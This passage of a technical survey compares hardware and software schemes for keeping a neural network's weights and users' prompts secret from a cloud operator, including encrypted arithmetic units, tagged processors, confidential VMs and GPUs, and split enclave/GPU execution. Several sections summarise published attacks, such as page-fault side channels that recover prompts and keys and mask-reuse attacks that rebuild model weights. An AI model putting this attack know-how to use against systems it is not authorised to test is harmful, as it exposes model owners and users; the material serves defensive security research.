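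The rules apply to each operand separately, so the processor can keep some of its speed. It may skip a multiplication when a public operand is zero, even if the other operand is secret. With secret weights and a public image, it can skip multiplications for black (zero-valued) pixels but not for zero weights. After the first layer, every activation depends on the secret weights, so the processor can't skip any multiplications.

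The design also adds a load instruction with a safe address operand, so a program can look up a table entry at a secret position without reading the whole table. This instruction works only inside a reserved region of fast memory, which is part of the first-level cache in the prototype. Software can query the region's size. Larger tables need either a full scan or oblivious RAM, a randomized method that hides which entry a program reads. A language model's table of token representations has tens of thousands of rows, too many for a first-level cache.

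Yu and colleagues assume an observer who sees in every clock cycle which storage bits on the chip hold data computed from secrets. They prove noninterference against this observer for an abstract model of a speculative processor, and describe how the model corresponds to their prototype. The prototype extends BOOM, an open processor design, and adds less than 5% to its area. It runs data-oblivious programs 8.8 times as fast as ordinary machines do on small data sets and 1.7 times as fast on large ones. However, ElAtali and colleagues put the overhead relative to unprotected code at about 35% for matrix multiplication and neural networks whose data do not fit in the cache.

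The design also has an instruction, ounseal, that removes the confidential label. It waits until all earlier instructions have finished, so a wrong prediction by the processor can't trigger it. But a program that uses ounseal on a weight releases that weight, so the program is part of the trusted code base. An enclave also has to stop the operating system from reading the data directly.

### Decrypt, compute, encrypt again

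Sequestered Encryption keeps all software out of the trusted code base. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (Tan, Fisseha and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a small hardware unit inside the processor's pipeline, with the decryption key in a private register. Secure instructions send ciphertexts to this unit and receive ciphertexts back, and no instruction returns a decrypted value.

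Each secret occupies 128 bits. The unit joins a 64-bit value to a fresh 64-bit random number, called a salt, and encrypts the pair as one block, for example with AES. Two encryptions of the same weight therefore look unrelated. For the neuron with weights 3 and −2, the first product, 3·4, goes through these steps:

1. The program encrypts the public input 4 with the instruction ENC, because secure arithmetic accepts only ciphertexts.
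2. The processor sends the ciphertexts of 3 and 4 to the unit with an instruction for signed multiplication.
3. The unit decrypts both and drops their salts.
4. Its arithmetic circuit computes 12.
5. A random number generator supplies a new salt, and the unit encrypts 12 together with it.
6. The unit outputs the ciphertext along with a signal that the result is ready.

ReLU requires two secure instructions. A comparison tests whether z is positive and returns an encrypted 1 or 0. An encrypted conditional move, CMOV, then takes this bit and the ciphertexts of z and zero, and returns a newly encrypted copy of the value the bit selects. Because the copy has a new salt, an observer cannot match it to either original.

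There are no secure jumps, loads or stores, because the processor's next actions would reveal information about any secret used as a jump condition or address. Ordinary jumps still work on public data. They could also branch on a ciphertext, but the outcome would reveal nothing about the encrypted value.

The AES version of dataflow authentication works in a similar way, but its enclave returns the outcome of each comparison unencrypted, so it has to check where every value came from. The Sequestered Encryption unit encrypts comparison outcomes too, so an operator who repeatedly adds constants to an encrypted weight and tests the result sees only fresh ciphertexts.

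The reported average slowdown is less than 2.5 times. Storing one weight per ciphertext also increases the memory needed for 8 billion weights from the usual 16 gigabytes to 128. The prototypes that Tan and colleagues examined have 14 secure instructions, all for integers and none for division, so softmax would need an approximation.

### A theorem for all programs and its demands on the circuit

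The main theorem of Tan and colleagues covers any sequence of secure instructions, so it does not depend on which program the operator runs. It compares two starting states that agree on everything public, where any two ciphertexts count as agreeing. If the same program runs to the end from both, the final states also agree on everything public, and the two runs take the same time.

The proof uses an unusually permissive type system. Every register except the one with the key counts as public, since it contains either public data or a ciphertext, so the rules reject almost nothing. The formal language includes encryption, arithmetic and the conditional move, but no jumps or memory access. Tan and colleagues extend the result to ordinary instructions by arguing that these cannot decrypt anything and can at worst corrupt a ciphertext.

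For simplicity, the proof assumes that an attacker never obtains enough encryptions for a salt to repeat. This assumption may not hold for a large network. Generating one token with 8 billion weights takes about 8 billion multiplications and as many additions, each of which needs a new salt. Among 16 billion random 64-bit salts, about seven pairs will match by chance. Two ciphertexts with the same salt are identical only if their values are also equal, so the leak is tiny, but the theorem does not cover it. Using 32-bit values would leave room for 96-bit salts and make repeats negligible.

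The theorem holds for a real processor only if its circuit meets three obligations:

- The encryption and the random number generator work correctly.
- The time at which a result appears does not depend on a secret.
- No secret reaches the unit's output unencrypted.

Tan and colleagues checked the second and third obligations with JasperGold, a commercial tool that searches a circuit for paths along which information can flow. They looked for paths from the key or a decrypted value to either of the unit's two outputs, the result and the ready signal. A plain noninterference test would count every ciphertext as a leak, so they replaced each finished ciphertext in the circuit model with an arbitrary value. The tool then finds only paths that bypass the encryption.

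They ran the check on seven designs, four of which contained deliberate flaws.

| Design | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default | separate hardware for each of the ten AES rounds | secure |
| Compact AES | one circuit repeated for all ten rounds | secure |
| Decryption cache | keeps recent results so that it need not decrypt them again | secure |
| Faulty compact AES | exposes partly encrypted results | reveals values and key |
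| Faulty multiplier | finishes early if an operand is zero | timing reveals zeros |
| Faulty cache | stores positive and negative values separately | timing reveals signs |
| Faulty RSA | decryption time depends on the key | timing reveals the key's length |

The tool gave the right verdict on all seven, and no check took more than seven minutes. In a neural network, the faulty cache would reveal the sign of z, which the encrypted conditional move is meant to hide. An attacker could then use binary search to recover the whole value.

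Tan and colleagues do not prove the first obligation. They leave the correctness of the encryption circuits to existing methods and assume a good source of randomness. Their test designs instead use a simple shift register, which is predictable and would not be safe in a product. The proof covers only digital signals, so it excludes leakage through power use, electromagnetic emissions and changes in the processor's frequency.

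### Tags that identify whose secret it is

BliMe, a processor design by ElAtali and colleagues, leaves secrets unencrypted in memory but tags each value. A tag of 0 means the value is public, and any other number identifies the client it belongs to. With 8-bit tags, the processor can distinguish 255 clients.

A client first connects to a security module, a separate chip that proves that the hardware is genuine and agrees on a key with the client. The module passes the key to an encryption engine in the processor. One instruction decrypts and tags the client's data in a single step, and another encrypts tagged results and clears the tag. The engine uses only the key that matches the tag, so software cannot encrypt one client's data with another client's key. Clients can send data to a server whose software they don't trust because BliMe has no counterpart to ounseal.

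During the computation, tags spread from operands to results. The processor raises a fault if a program uses a tagged value in a way that isn't allowed in data-oblivious code. The fault depends on the tag, regardless of the value. If a programmer writes ReLU with a branch, the program faults both for z = 3 and for z = −1, so an observer learns nothing about z from the fault.

The hardware can't detect when a tagged value has stopped being sensitive. A program that decrypts a message and checks it for tampering therefore cannot branch on the outcome. It has to continue as though the check had succeeded and report any failure in the encrypted result. Likewise, a program running a language model cannot branch on the model's end marker to stop generating text.

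BliMe slows programs mainly because the processor has to fetch tags from memory along with the data. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, standard benchmark programs took 23% longer on average. Much of this overhead arose because the surrounding system used a full-sized memory transfer for each small group of tags. When ElAtali and colleagues simulated smaller transfers, the overhead fell to 8%. Power consumption rose by less than 1.5% in the vendor tool's estimate.

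ElAtali and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked proof in F*, a programming language for verified software. It shows that changing a tagged value never affects an untagged value, a tag, the program counter (the address of the current instruction) or which addresses the cache holds. The proof covers a model processor with eight instructions that each finish in one cycle, so it leaves out speculation and variable timing. The actual circuit is far more complicated, and its security depends on careful engineering. In the hardware description, they gave tagged values a separate data type, which made the compiler report every place where such values reached circuitry that ignores tags. Tan and colleagues checked real circuits, but only those of one small unit, whereas BliMe changes the whole processor.

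Unencrypted memory also gives a hostile operator more ways to attack. BliMe relies on memory returning exactly what the processor stored, tags included. Rowhammer, which flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory cells, could clear a tag. Someone with physical access could connect to the memory bus and read the weights directly. ElAtali and colleagues exclude both attacks. Under Sequestered Encryption, someone reading the bus would see ciphertexts.

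### Blinded pointers and a tagged matrix unit

BLACKOUT avoids memory tags by attaching secrecy to pointers. It builds on CHERI, a processor architecture that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which carry limits and permissions that the hardware enforces. ElAtali and colleagues add blinded capabilities and reserve some areas of memory for them. When a program loads a value through a blinded capability, the processor marks the register as secret and then applies rules similar to BliMe's. A programming mistake that would otherwise silently leak a secret now causes a visible error.

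In ElAtali and colleagues' benchmarks, BLACKOUT slowed a CHERI processor by 1.5%. Compared with a processor that has neither CHERI nor blinding, the slowdown was 23.5%. BLACKOUT therefore adds little slowdown for an owner who already wants CHERI's protection against memory bugs. They list an evaluation among their contributions but no formal proof.

However, BLACKOUT's typical attacker is another program on the same machine, and the design relies on the operating system to keep secret memory from reaching other processes. The cloud operator controls the operating system, so BLACKOUT alone protects a model owner less than BliMe does.

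Most of the arithmetic in a network runs on accelerators, which a tagged processor does not cover. Dolma, the secured version of the Gemmini matrix unit, extends BliMe's tags to an accelerator. Because the unit has a regular structure, ElAtali and colleagues could give each matrix row a single tag instead of tracking a tag in each multiplier. A small circuit works out the output row's tag before the numbers enter the grid of multipliers, and a queue delivers the tag with the result.

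The unit's internal memory has tags too. Otherwise a malicious operating system could wait until a program had loaded its secrets into the unit, then switch to another program and read them. Commands to the unit are not allowed to contain tagged values, because a command determines which addresses the unit reads and which operation it performs.

ElAtali and colleagues ran the image network ResNet-50 on 100 pictures using an FPGA. The overhead averaged 5.6% across three grid sizes and was 4.4% for the largest, which had 32 rows and 32 columns. Most of the overhead came from BliMe's memory tags. The largest grid also needed about 17% more circuitry and 16.5% more power. The team extended the F* proof to show that an accelerator leaks nothing if its public outputs never depend on its tagged inputs, and that a model of a matrix unit satisfies this condition. As with BliMe, the proof does not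 cover the actual circuit.

### When the secret is the owner's weights

In the ResNet-50 experiment, the client's picture is secret and the model's weights are untagged, so the operator can read the weights. An owner could import the weights as tagged data instead, but BliMe's rules would then determine who can read the answer.

| Weights | Inputs | What the processor does | Who can decrypt the answer |
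|---|---|---|---|
| public | user's tag | gives the answer the user's tag | the user |
| owner's tag | public | gives the answer the owner's tag | the owner |
| owner's tag | user's tag | raises a fault | nobody |
| shared tag | shared tag | gives the answer the shared tag | anyone with the shared key |

If the inputs are public, the weights stay hidden, but the owner must decrypt every answer and send it to the user. A dishonest operator can then again pass off an encrypted weight as an answer. If the owner and user both want secrecy, the processor faults the first time it multiplies a weight by an input. ElAtali and colleagues forbid mixing two parties' secrets because it would be unclear who owns the result. A key shared by the owner and user prevents the fault, but then a user who obtains the exported weights from the operator can decrypt them.

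To serve customers with secret inputs, the hardware would therefore need a new rule that allows a value to carry both parties' tags and encrypts it for the user once it is a finished answer. The tags can't show whether a value is a finished answer, because they record only whose data went into it. The sum of a weight w1 and the user's input x would also have both tags, and a user who received it could subtract x to obtain the weight. To release only finished answers, the hardware must verify which program produced them. It could attest the inference code or use labels like those in dataflow authentication. Either way, the network's own code returns to the trusted code base, while the operating system and the rest of the server's software can stay outside it.

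Sequestered Encryption has the same gap. Public inputs can enter its unit through ENC, but the unit contains only the owner's key, so every result comes out encrypted under that key. The theorem guarantees that nothing leaks before someone decrypts a result, but the owner must decide which ciphertexts are safe to decrypt.

Yu and colleagues' instruction set fits the owner's situation better, because it assumes a trusted program inside an enclave. That program could mark both the weights and the user's input as confidential, run the network, encrypt the answer for the user and remove the label from the encrypted copy. It could also release the result of the end-marker test and stop early. ElAtali and colleagues object that checking arbitrary third-party code by attestation is unrealistic, but this objection is weaker here because a model owner can write or inspect the inference code. Their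 other objection still applies, because an attacker who exploits a bug in that code could call ounseal on the weights.

### Silicon, prototypes and simulation

Arm and Microsoft have developed CHERI processors, and commercial chips offer modes that make instruction timing independent of operands. In published work, hardware that tags or re-encrypts secrets is at an earlier stage. BliMe, BLACKOUT and Dolma run on FPGAs, and BliMe's 8% figure comes from a simulator. ElAtali and colleagues did not build BliMe's security module, but they point to comparable chips from Google and Apple. Yu and colleagues released their modified BOOM processor as an open design, and Tan and colleagues did the same with their seven versions of the Sequestered Encryption unit.

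Dolma's prototype runs at only 50 megahertz, but a rough calculation shows that it does much less work than homomorphic encryption. Its largest grid performs at most 1,024 multiplications per cycle, or about 51 billion per second. Processing 128 input tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes about a trillion multiplications, which would take Dolma about 20 seconds. You and colleagues needed 94.5 seconds with homomorphic encryption on an H100. The estimate for Dolma is too low because it ignores the time needed to move the weights and to compute everything other than matrix products.

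Production language models run mostly on GPUs, which ElAtali and colleagues leave to future work. GPU programs have their own branches and memory accesses, so a GPU needs rules for control flow as well as for matrix rows, and it may not benefit from tagging whole rows. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero and would have to disable this for tagged data.

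## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

The confidential hardware that a model owner can rent today isolates a whole virtual machine, along with any GPU attached to it. It does not track secrets inside a program, and the software in the virtual machine has to avoid leaking them through side channels. A virtual machine, called the guest, is a simulated computer that runs on a physical machine controlled by the operator's software, called the host.

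Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the guest's memory with a key that the host never obtains. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in TDX. The memory controller holds a separate key for each guest. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, carries out the host's requests to assign memory to the guest or schedule its work. If the host tries to read the guest's private memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

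Large language models also need GPUs. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the mode as extending the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU and notes that detailed specifications are scarce. The whole network stays inside the boundary in this mode, while other designs use an unprotected GPU for part of the work.

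### Where the weights are in plaintext

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a machine with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, from the generation after Hopper. Suppose a model owner wants to run a model on it and has put an encrypted weight file in cloud storage. The weights reach the GPUs in these steps:

1. The guest obtains the key to the weight file through attestation, which here also includes a signed report from each GPU.
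2. The guest decrypts the file in its private memory.
3. The GPU driver encrypts the weights again, with a key that the guest shares with the GPU, and puts them in a buffer that the host can read.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and keeps the weights in its own memory.

| Place | Form of the weights |
|---|---|
| Cloud storage | encrypted with the owner's key |
| Guest memory | plaintext to the guest's software, ciphertext on the memory chips |
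| CPU caches and registers | plaintext |
| Transfer buffer and link to the GPU | encrypted with the shared key |
| GPU memory | encrypted, according to Asad and Grunseid |
| The GPU's arithmetic units | plaintext |
| Links between GPUs | encrypted |

Data must pass through a buffer because the GPU cannot read the guest's private memory directly. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-IO are extensions designed to allow direct access, but according to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not support them yet.

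The entry for GPU memory warrants some caution because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security properties rather than testing them. Whether the memory is encrypted matters most to an owner who fears physical attacks.

Every program inside the guest could reach the plaintext, so the operating system, the GPU driver and the inference server all belong to the trusted code base. The attested software must also not let the operator log in. The TDX module and the GPU's firmware have to be correct too. In a review of TDX 1.5, Google notes that earlier assessments found vulnerabilities in TDX 1.0 and in the module's firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the GPU system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

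### How much slower models run

Encrypting the weights on their way to the GPU takes little time. Asad and Grunseid measured a rate of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, loading the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 1.6 seconds, and the service does this only when it starts.

Sending commands to the GPU causes a more persistent delay. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU submits each one over a channel that confidential mode encrypts. In confidential mode, each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid then imitated one step of text generation with about 181 submissions. The step took 2.64 milliseconds normally and 6.36 in confidential mode. The slower submissions account for about 2.2 of the additional 3.7 milliseconds.

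Software can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence once and submitting it as a unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. With a CUDA graph, the same step took 2.50 milliseconds normally and 2.59 in confidential mode.

Measured overheads therefore vary widely with the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* and found much larger losses than Asad and Grunseid did in their best configurations.

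| Measured by | Set-up | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 15.0% fewer tokens per second, 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 17.5% fewer tokens per second, 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, unmodified serving software | penalty of 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, patched software with CUDA graphs | penalty under 1% |
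| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), four B200s | penalty of about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | penalty of about 3% |

Wang and colleagues give the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential rate, whereas the table uses the normal rate. They did not profile the system, so their data can't show whether slow submissions caused the losses. The larger model also reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode, compared with 1.01 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

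Encrypted traffic between GPUs adds overhead that CUDA graphs do not remove. In confidential mode, four B200s produced 94% of the throughput of eight, so an owner can reduce this overhead by using no more GPUs than the model needs. Training requires more communication than inference, and confidential mode slowed it by 10–13% on eight GPUs.

The lowest overhead figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on its newer B300 GPUs. Even the 39% penalty is small compared with the overhead of homomorphic encryption, which took more than 90 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights.

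### What the host still sees

The host can't read the guest's memory, but it still schedules the guest, manages the physical memory and shares the processor's caches with it.

| Signal | What the host can learn | Protection and threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | which blocks of memory the guest uses, and in what order | outside the vendors' threat models, though TDX blocks direct access to the page tables |
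| Shared caches | which 64-byte pieces of a block the guest uses | outside the vendors' threat models |
| Transfers to and from the GPU | when data moves, and how much | encryption hides the contents but not the size |
| GPU scheduling | how long a program occupies a shared GPU | confidential mode restricts precise timers and profiling |

A page is a block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes. A page fault occurs when a program uses a page that is unavailable. On SEV-SNP, the host can make pages unavailable and record each fault. Intel tried to prevent this in TDX by giving only the TDX module access to the relevant tables. Hornetz and colleagues found that the host can get the same information through a function that TDX provides for managing and moving guests.

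Intel also added a defence against single-stepping, an attack in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction to observe it in fine detail. *TDXploit* describes a flaw in the defence that made single-stepping possible again, with an accuracy above 99.99%.

Transfer sizes reveal less, but the host can easily observe them because the buffers lie in memory it can read. When the guest loads a model, the amount of data transferred indicates the model's size. The driver cuts large transfers into pieces of about half a megabyte, which may obscure where one layer ends and the next begins. During generation, many serving programs copy each new token back to the CPU, so the host can estimate the length of an answer by counting transfers.

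### Prompts recovered from a TDX guest

Hornetz and colleagues tested what a malicious host could learn about a language model from page faults and caches, without physical access to the machine. They ran llama.cpp, a widely used inference program, in a TDX guest with one processor core and no GPU. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about 1 billion weights each.

They observed tokenization, the step that converts text into token numbers before the network runs. The program looks up pieces of the text in a table whose entries have fixed places in memory, so the addresses it reads from reveal the text. A program such as y = table[w] leaks w in the same way.

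The preparation took about six hours, once for each running copy of the program. After that, one observation of each prompt was enough. Hornetz and colleagues used 500 questions from a standard dataset and had another language model clean up the recovered text. They scored each result by how many characters would have to change to match the original.

| Model | Average similarity | Prompts recovered exactly |
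|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 91.5% | 287 of 500 |
| Gemma 3 | 94.2% | 316 of 500 |

They also invented 500 personal profiles and submitted them as prompts. The host recovered the US Social Security number exactly in 90.8% of cases with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma.

The attacker recovers prompts from the lookups but learns nothing about the model's weights. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is often public, but not its weights. Moving the network to a confidential GPU would not stop the attack, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU.

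In another experiment from the same study, a malicious host recovered an AES key from a guest by watching which entries of a lookup table the encryption code used. This is more worrying for a model owner, because if the guest decrypted its weight file with such code, the host might learn the file's key and could then decrypt the copy in cloud storage. Modern processors have AES instructions that need no such table, and Asad and Grunseid report that their system uses them for GPU transfers. The owner should check that the program that loads the weights also uses these instructions.

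Page faults could also show which experts a mixture-of-experts model chooses when it runs on a CPU, because each expert's weights fill many pages. Hornetz and colleagues did not test this.

Intel (2026), in an announcement also titled *TDXRay*, replied that software inside the guest can prevent such attacks by following Intel's side-channel guidelines. This makes whoever writes the inference program responsible for preventing them. Hornetz and colleagues propose hardware changes as well, such as letting a guest forbid the host from blocking certain pages.

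### Identifying a network from its GPU time

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies what one program can learn about another that shares its GPU. By default, NVIDIA GPUs let programs take turns, and in these tests a turn lasted at most about 2.1 milliseconds. The attacking program only measured how long the other program's turns took. When the other program runs a neural network, these times form a pattern that depends on the network's layers.

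The victim program trained one of 20 well-known image networks, such as versions of VGG and ResNet. Kim and colleagues had recorded all 20 beforehand and trained a classifier to tell them apart. On three consumer graphics cards, the classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.40%. This score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a network with how often it recognises each network. When other programs ran in the background, the average fell to 73.74%, and the worst result was 50.16%.

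In what Kim and colleagues call model recovery, the attacker only picks a known layout from a list and obtains no weights. The test does not show that the attacker could reconstruct a layout it had never recorded.

The experiment did not use confidential mode. If a confidential virtual machine has a GPU to itself, no program outside that machine takes turns using the GPU. The measurement also depends on a timing function that, according to Asad and Grunseid, is unreliable in confidential mode and sometimes returns negative times. The study therefore identifies a risk of sharing GPUs but does not demonstrate an attack on the configuration that clouds sell for confidential inference.

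Cloud providers can also divide a data-centre GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the processing units and cache. *Behind Bars* (2026) reports that activity in one partition still affects timing in another, so an attacker could infer when a victim launched kernels, including during language-model inference. This again reveals a pattern of activity rather than the weights. Attacks on the weights use other signals, such as the timing of arithmetic or traffic on the memory bus.

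### Checking the messages an enclave sends

A program can also leak a secret through its messages, even if it encrypts every one. Gollamudi, Chong and Arden (2019), in *Information Flow Control for Distributed Trusted Execution Environments*, give this example, in which h is a secret and ch a communication channel:

```
if h then send ch (enc (sign msg)) else ()
```

The host can't read h or the message, but it relays all of the enclave's traffic, so it can infer that h is true if a message is sent and false if none is.

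Gollamudi and colleagues designed a formal language, DFLATE, whose type checker rejects this program. Like the checker of Mitchell and colleagues, it gives every point in a program a context label. Each channel has a type that says what its messages may contain, and a separate label that limits which secrets may influence the decision to send one. A program may send a message only if

context label ⊑ channel label

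The channel passes through the host, so its label can't cover secrets that the host is not allowed to know. In the example, the context depends on the secret h, so the condition fails. The programmer can fix the leak by always sending a message and letting h determine only its encrypted contents.

If an inference service sends each encrypted token to the user immediately and stops at the model's end marker, the host can learn the answer's length by counting the messages. The owner must either have the service send a fixed number of messages per answer or let the host learn the length.

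DFLATE identifies each enclave by its code, in effect by a hash that attestation can confirm. An owner can therefore allow a particular enclave to use the weights without trusting the machine that runs it. Gollamudi and colleagues prove noninterference for confidentiality, even against an attacker who follows the program's execution on a compromised host but can't see inside the enclave. Their integrity guarantee is weaker because a host can always suppress messages or replay old ones.

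DFLATE's proof does not cover timing, termination, speculative execution or the enclave's memory accesses. It also treats all ciphertexts the attacker can't decrypt as indistinguishable, so it does not account for their length. A tokenizer with the leak that Hornetz and colleagues exploited could therefore pass DFLATE's checks. Gollamudi and colleagues expected future enclave designs to close some of these channels, but in 2026 Intel still held software responsible for preventing leaks from such lookups.

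### Hiding memory accesses inside the guest

The main remedy for page and cache leaks is data-oblivious code. Matrix products are already data-oblivious, so programmers mostly need to change lookups and shortcuts that skip part of a network.

Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's lookup table with one whose accesses look the same for every piece of text. This made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, depending on the maximum length of an entry. Each token still took only microseconds, far less than running the network, so this protection is practical for short prompts.

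Shortcuts inside the network are harder to protect. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training networks with a very wide final layer inside a TDX guest. The largest network has about 325,000 output neurons, one for each possible label of a Wikipedia article. To save work, the program computes only the neurons likely to respond strongly to a given input, which it finds using a hash function that tends to group similar lists of numbers together. The neurons it reads depend on both the weights and the input, so an ordinary version would reveal something about both to the host.

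TENNOR hides the selection by going through the neurons in a fixed order and fetching the inputs that need each one. It does this with sorting and lookup methods whose memory accesses don't depend on the values. Qu and colleagues prove that someone who knows only the public parameters, including which input features are non-zero, could simulate everything the host observes. The proof covers the algorithm's memory accesses, but not timing, power use or changes a compiler might introduce.

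For comparison, Qu and colleagues built a version that uses a general form of oblivious RAM. On the largest network, that version took 208 hours to process one batch of 32 examples, while TENNOR took about 26 minutes. Even with TENNOR, one pass through the whole training set would take an estimated 24,364 hours, or nearly three years. A pass through the smallest of the three datasets would take about 30 hours.

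Figures from Qu and colleagues suggest that skipping neurons may not be worthwhile when the program has to hide which ones it skips. They describe an optional first step that hides the non-zero inputs by processing all 1.6 million input features for each of the 128 neurons in the first layer. For a batch of 32, this takes about 6.6 billion multiplications and adds at most 0.07%, or about 1.1 seconds, to a running time of about 26 minutes. Computing all 325,000 output neurons for the same batch would take about 1.3 billion multiplications, or roughly 0.2 seconds at that rate. Training would also have to calculate and apply changes to the weights, which might take several times as long, but still far less than 26 minutes.

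## Splitting a network between an enclave and an unprotected GPU

A confidential GPU keeps the whole network inside the protected boundary, but most GPUs have no confidential mode. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in June 2024 an H100, which has the mode, cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, a consumer card without it, cost less than $2,000. An owner could instead run everything in an enclave on the machine's CPU, but this can make the network up to 50 times slower. Split execution is a compromise that keeps a small part of the computation in the enclave and sends the rest to a GPU whose memory the operator can read.

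Most split designs target models that run on a customer's own device, where the user is also the operator. They keep softmax, normalization and activation functions, which need little computation, in the enclave and send the matrix products, which take most of the time, to the GPU. Because the matrices contain the weights, the owner has to disguise them first. The enclave must then be able to correct the GPU's result in less time than it would take to compute the product itself, or there would be no reason to use the GPU.

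### Four disguises for a 2×2 matrix

Take a layer with two neurons and no bias, and let each column of W hold one neuron's weights:

```
W =   3   1
     −2   4
```

The input x = (4, 5) gives xW = (12 − 10, 4 + 20) = (2, 24). *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces seven published systems' methods of disguising weights to four operations. Six of the systems use just one of the four operations.

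| Disguise | Rows of the matrix the GPU holds | What the GPU returns | How the enclave recovers (2, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the columns | (1, 3), (4, −2) | (24, 2) | swaps the two entries |
| Scale the columns by 2 and 5 | (6, 5), (−4, 20) | (4, 120) | divides by 2 and 5 |
| Sparse mask: add 6 to one weight | (3, 7), (−2, 4) | (2, 48) | subtracts 4·6 from the second entry |
| Low-rank mask: add (3, 1) to the first row and twice that to the second | (6, 2), (4, 6) | (44, 38) | computes 4 + 2·5 = 14 and subtracts 14·(3, 1) |

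Offloading saves computation only for larger matrices. With 4,096 rows and columns, the matrix product takes about 16.8 million multiplications for each input, while undoing the scaling takes 4,096 divisions and removing a mask built from a single row pattern takes 8,192 multiplications.

Some systems disguise the activations too. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how TransLinkGuard, one of the seven, shuffles the rows of a matrix in each layer. The enclave must shuffle that matrix's input to match. An operator who knew the input could compare its order before and after the shuffle and work out the secret shuffle, so the enclave first adds a random mask m to the input.

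Suppose the GPU holds W with its two rows swapped, and m is (7, 3). The enclave computes x + m = (11, 8), swaps the entries and sends (8, 11). The GPU returns (17, 43). The enclave subtracts mW = (15, 19) and again gets (2, 24).

Real systems do this with integers modulo a large prime. If the enclave draws every entry of m uniformly at random and uses m only once, x + m is equally likely to be any vector, whatever x is. This is a one-time pad, so x stays secret however much computing power the attacker has.

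### Masks from a fixed stock

The difficulty is computing mW, a product of the same size as xW. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix that needs the mask has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds for each such product on the processor, which adds up to over 2 seconds per token across the model's 32 layers.

A shortcut is to prepare K random vectors n₁ to n_K in advance and store them with their products n₁W to n_KW. For each input, the enclave draws fresh random coefficients and computes

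m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

It combines the stored products in the same way to obtain mW. With ten stored vectors, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and the table occupies 0.7 megabytes, while the matrix would need 224 megabytes.

Each mask is a different combination of the same ten vectors. Suppose the enclave stored only the vector (1, 3). The second entry of every mask would then be three times the first, so adding a mask to x would not change the value of three times the first entry minus the second. For x = (4, 5), that value is 3·4 − 5 = 7. With the masks (2, 6) and (10, 30), the GPU receives (6, 11) and (14, 35), and it can compute 7 from either one. In the Llama layer, ten stored vectors leave 14,326 independent combinations of the 14,336 entries unprotected.

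Ten random vectors can supply only ten one-time pads, because combining them adds no randomness. The enclave needs a mask for every token in every layer, so a 128-token prompt needs more than twelve times as many masks as the vectors can supply. The attack by Saini and colleagues has a similar threshold. It failed when they had characterized the masks from fewer than K observations, and succeeded every time once they had K.

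A single-threaded program took about 6.2 minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B, 14.3 minutes for Gemma 3 27B, 25.4 for Llama-3-70B and 100.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

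These experiments used a simulation of TransLinkGuard's protocol, not a commercial product. Saini and colleagues added the fixed stock of masks, arguing that such a system would need it to run a language model at a useful speed. They also assumed an active attacker who can choose the inputs that the enclave masks. An enclave could detect unusual inputs and refuse them. They did not test this defence, but they expect it would make the attack harder without fixing the flaw. Storing more vectors only lengthens the attack in proportion, and an enclave with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most 56 per layer.

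The same weakness affects a defense against tampering. Soter and TSQP, two other split systems, hide test inputs among the real ones and check the GPU's answers to them. The enclave makes each test by mixing inputs from a stored set of ten, so the operator can learn to recognize the tests, answer them correctly and falsify the other answers.

### When the original model is public

The attack on reused masks requires no prior knowledge of the weights, but other attacks start from a public model. Many owners fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on private data, and this usually changes each weight only a little.

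Suppose the public model's version of the private column (3, −2) is (3.1, −1.9). Scaling turns the private column into (6, −4) and permuting moves it elsewhere in the matrix, but it still points in almost the same direction as the public column. Columns in a real matrix have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A 2025 attack called ArrowMatch uses this similarity to undo both the scaling and the permutation.

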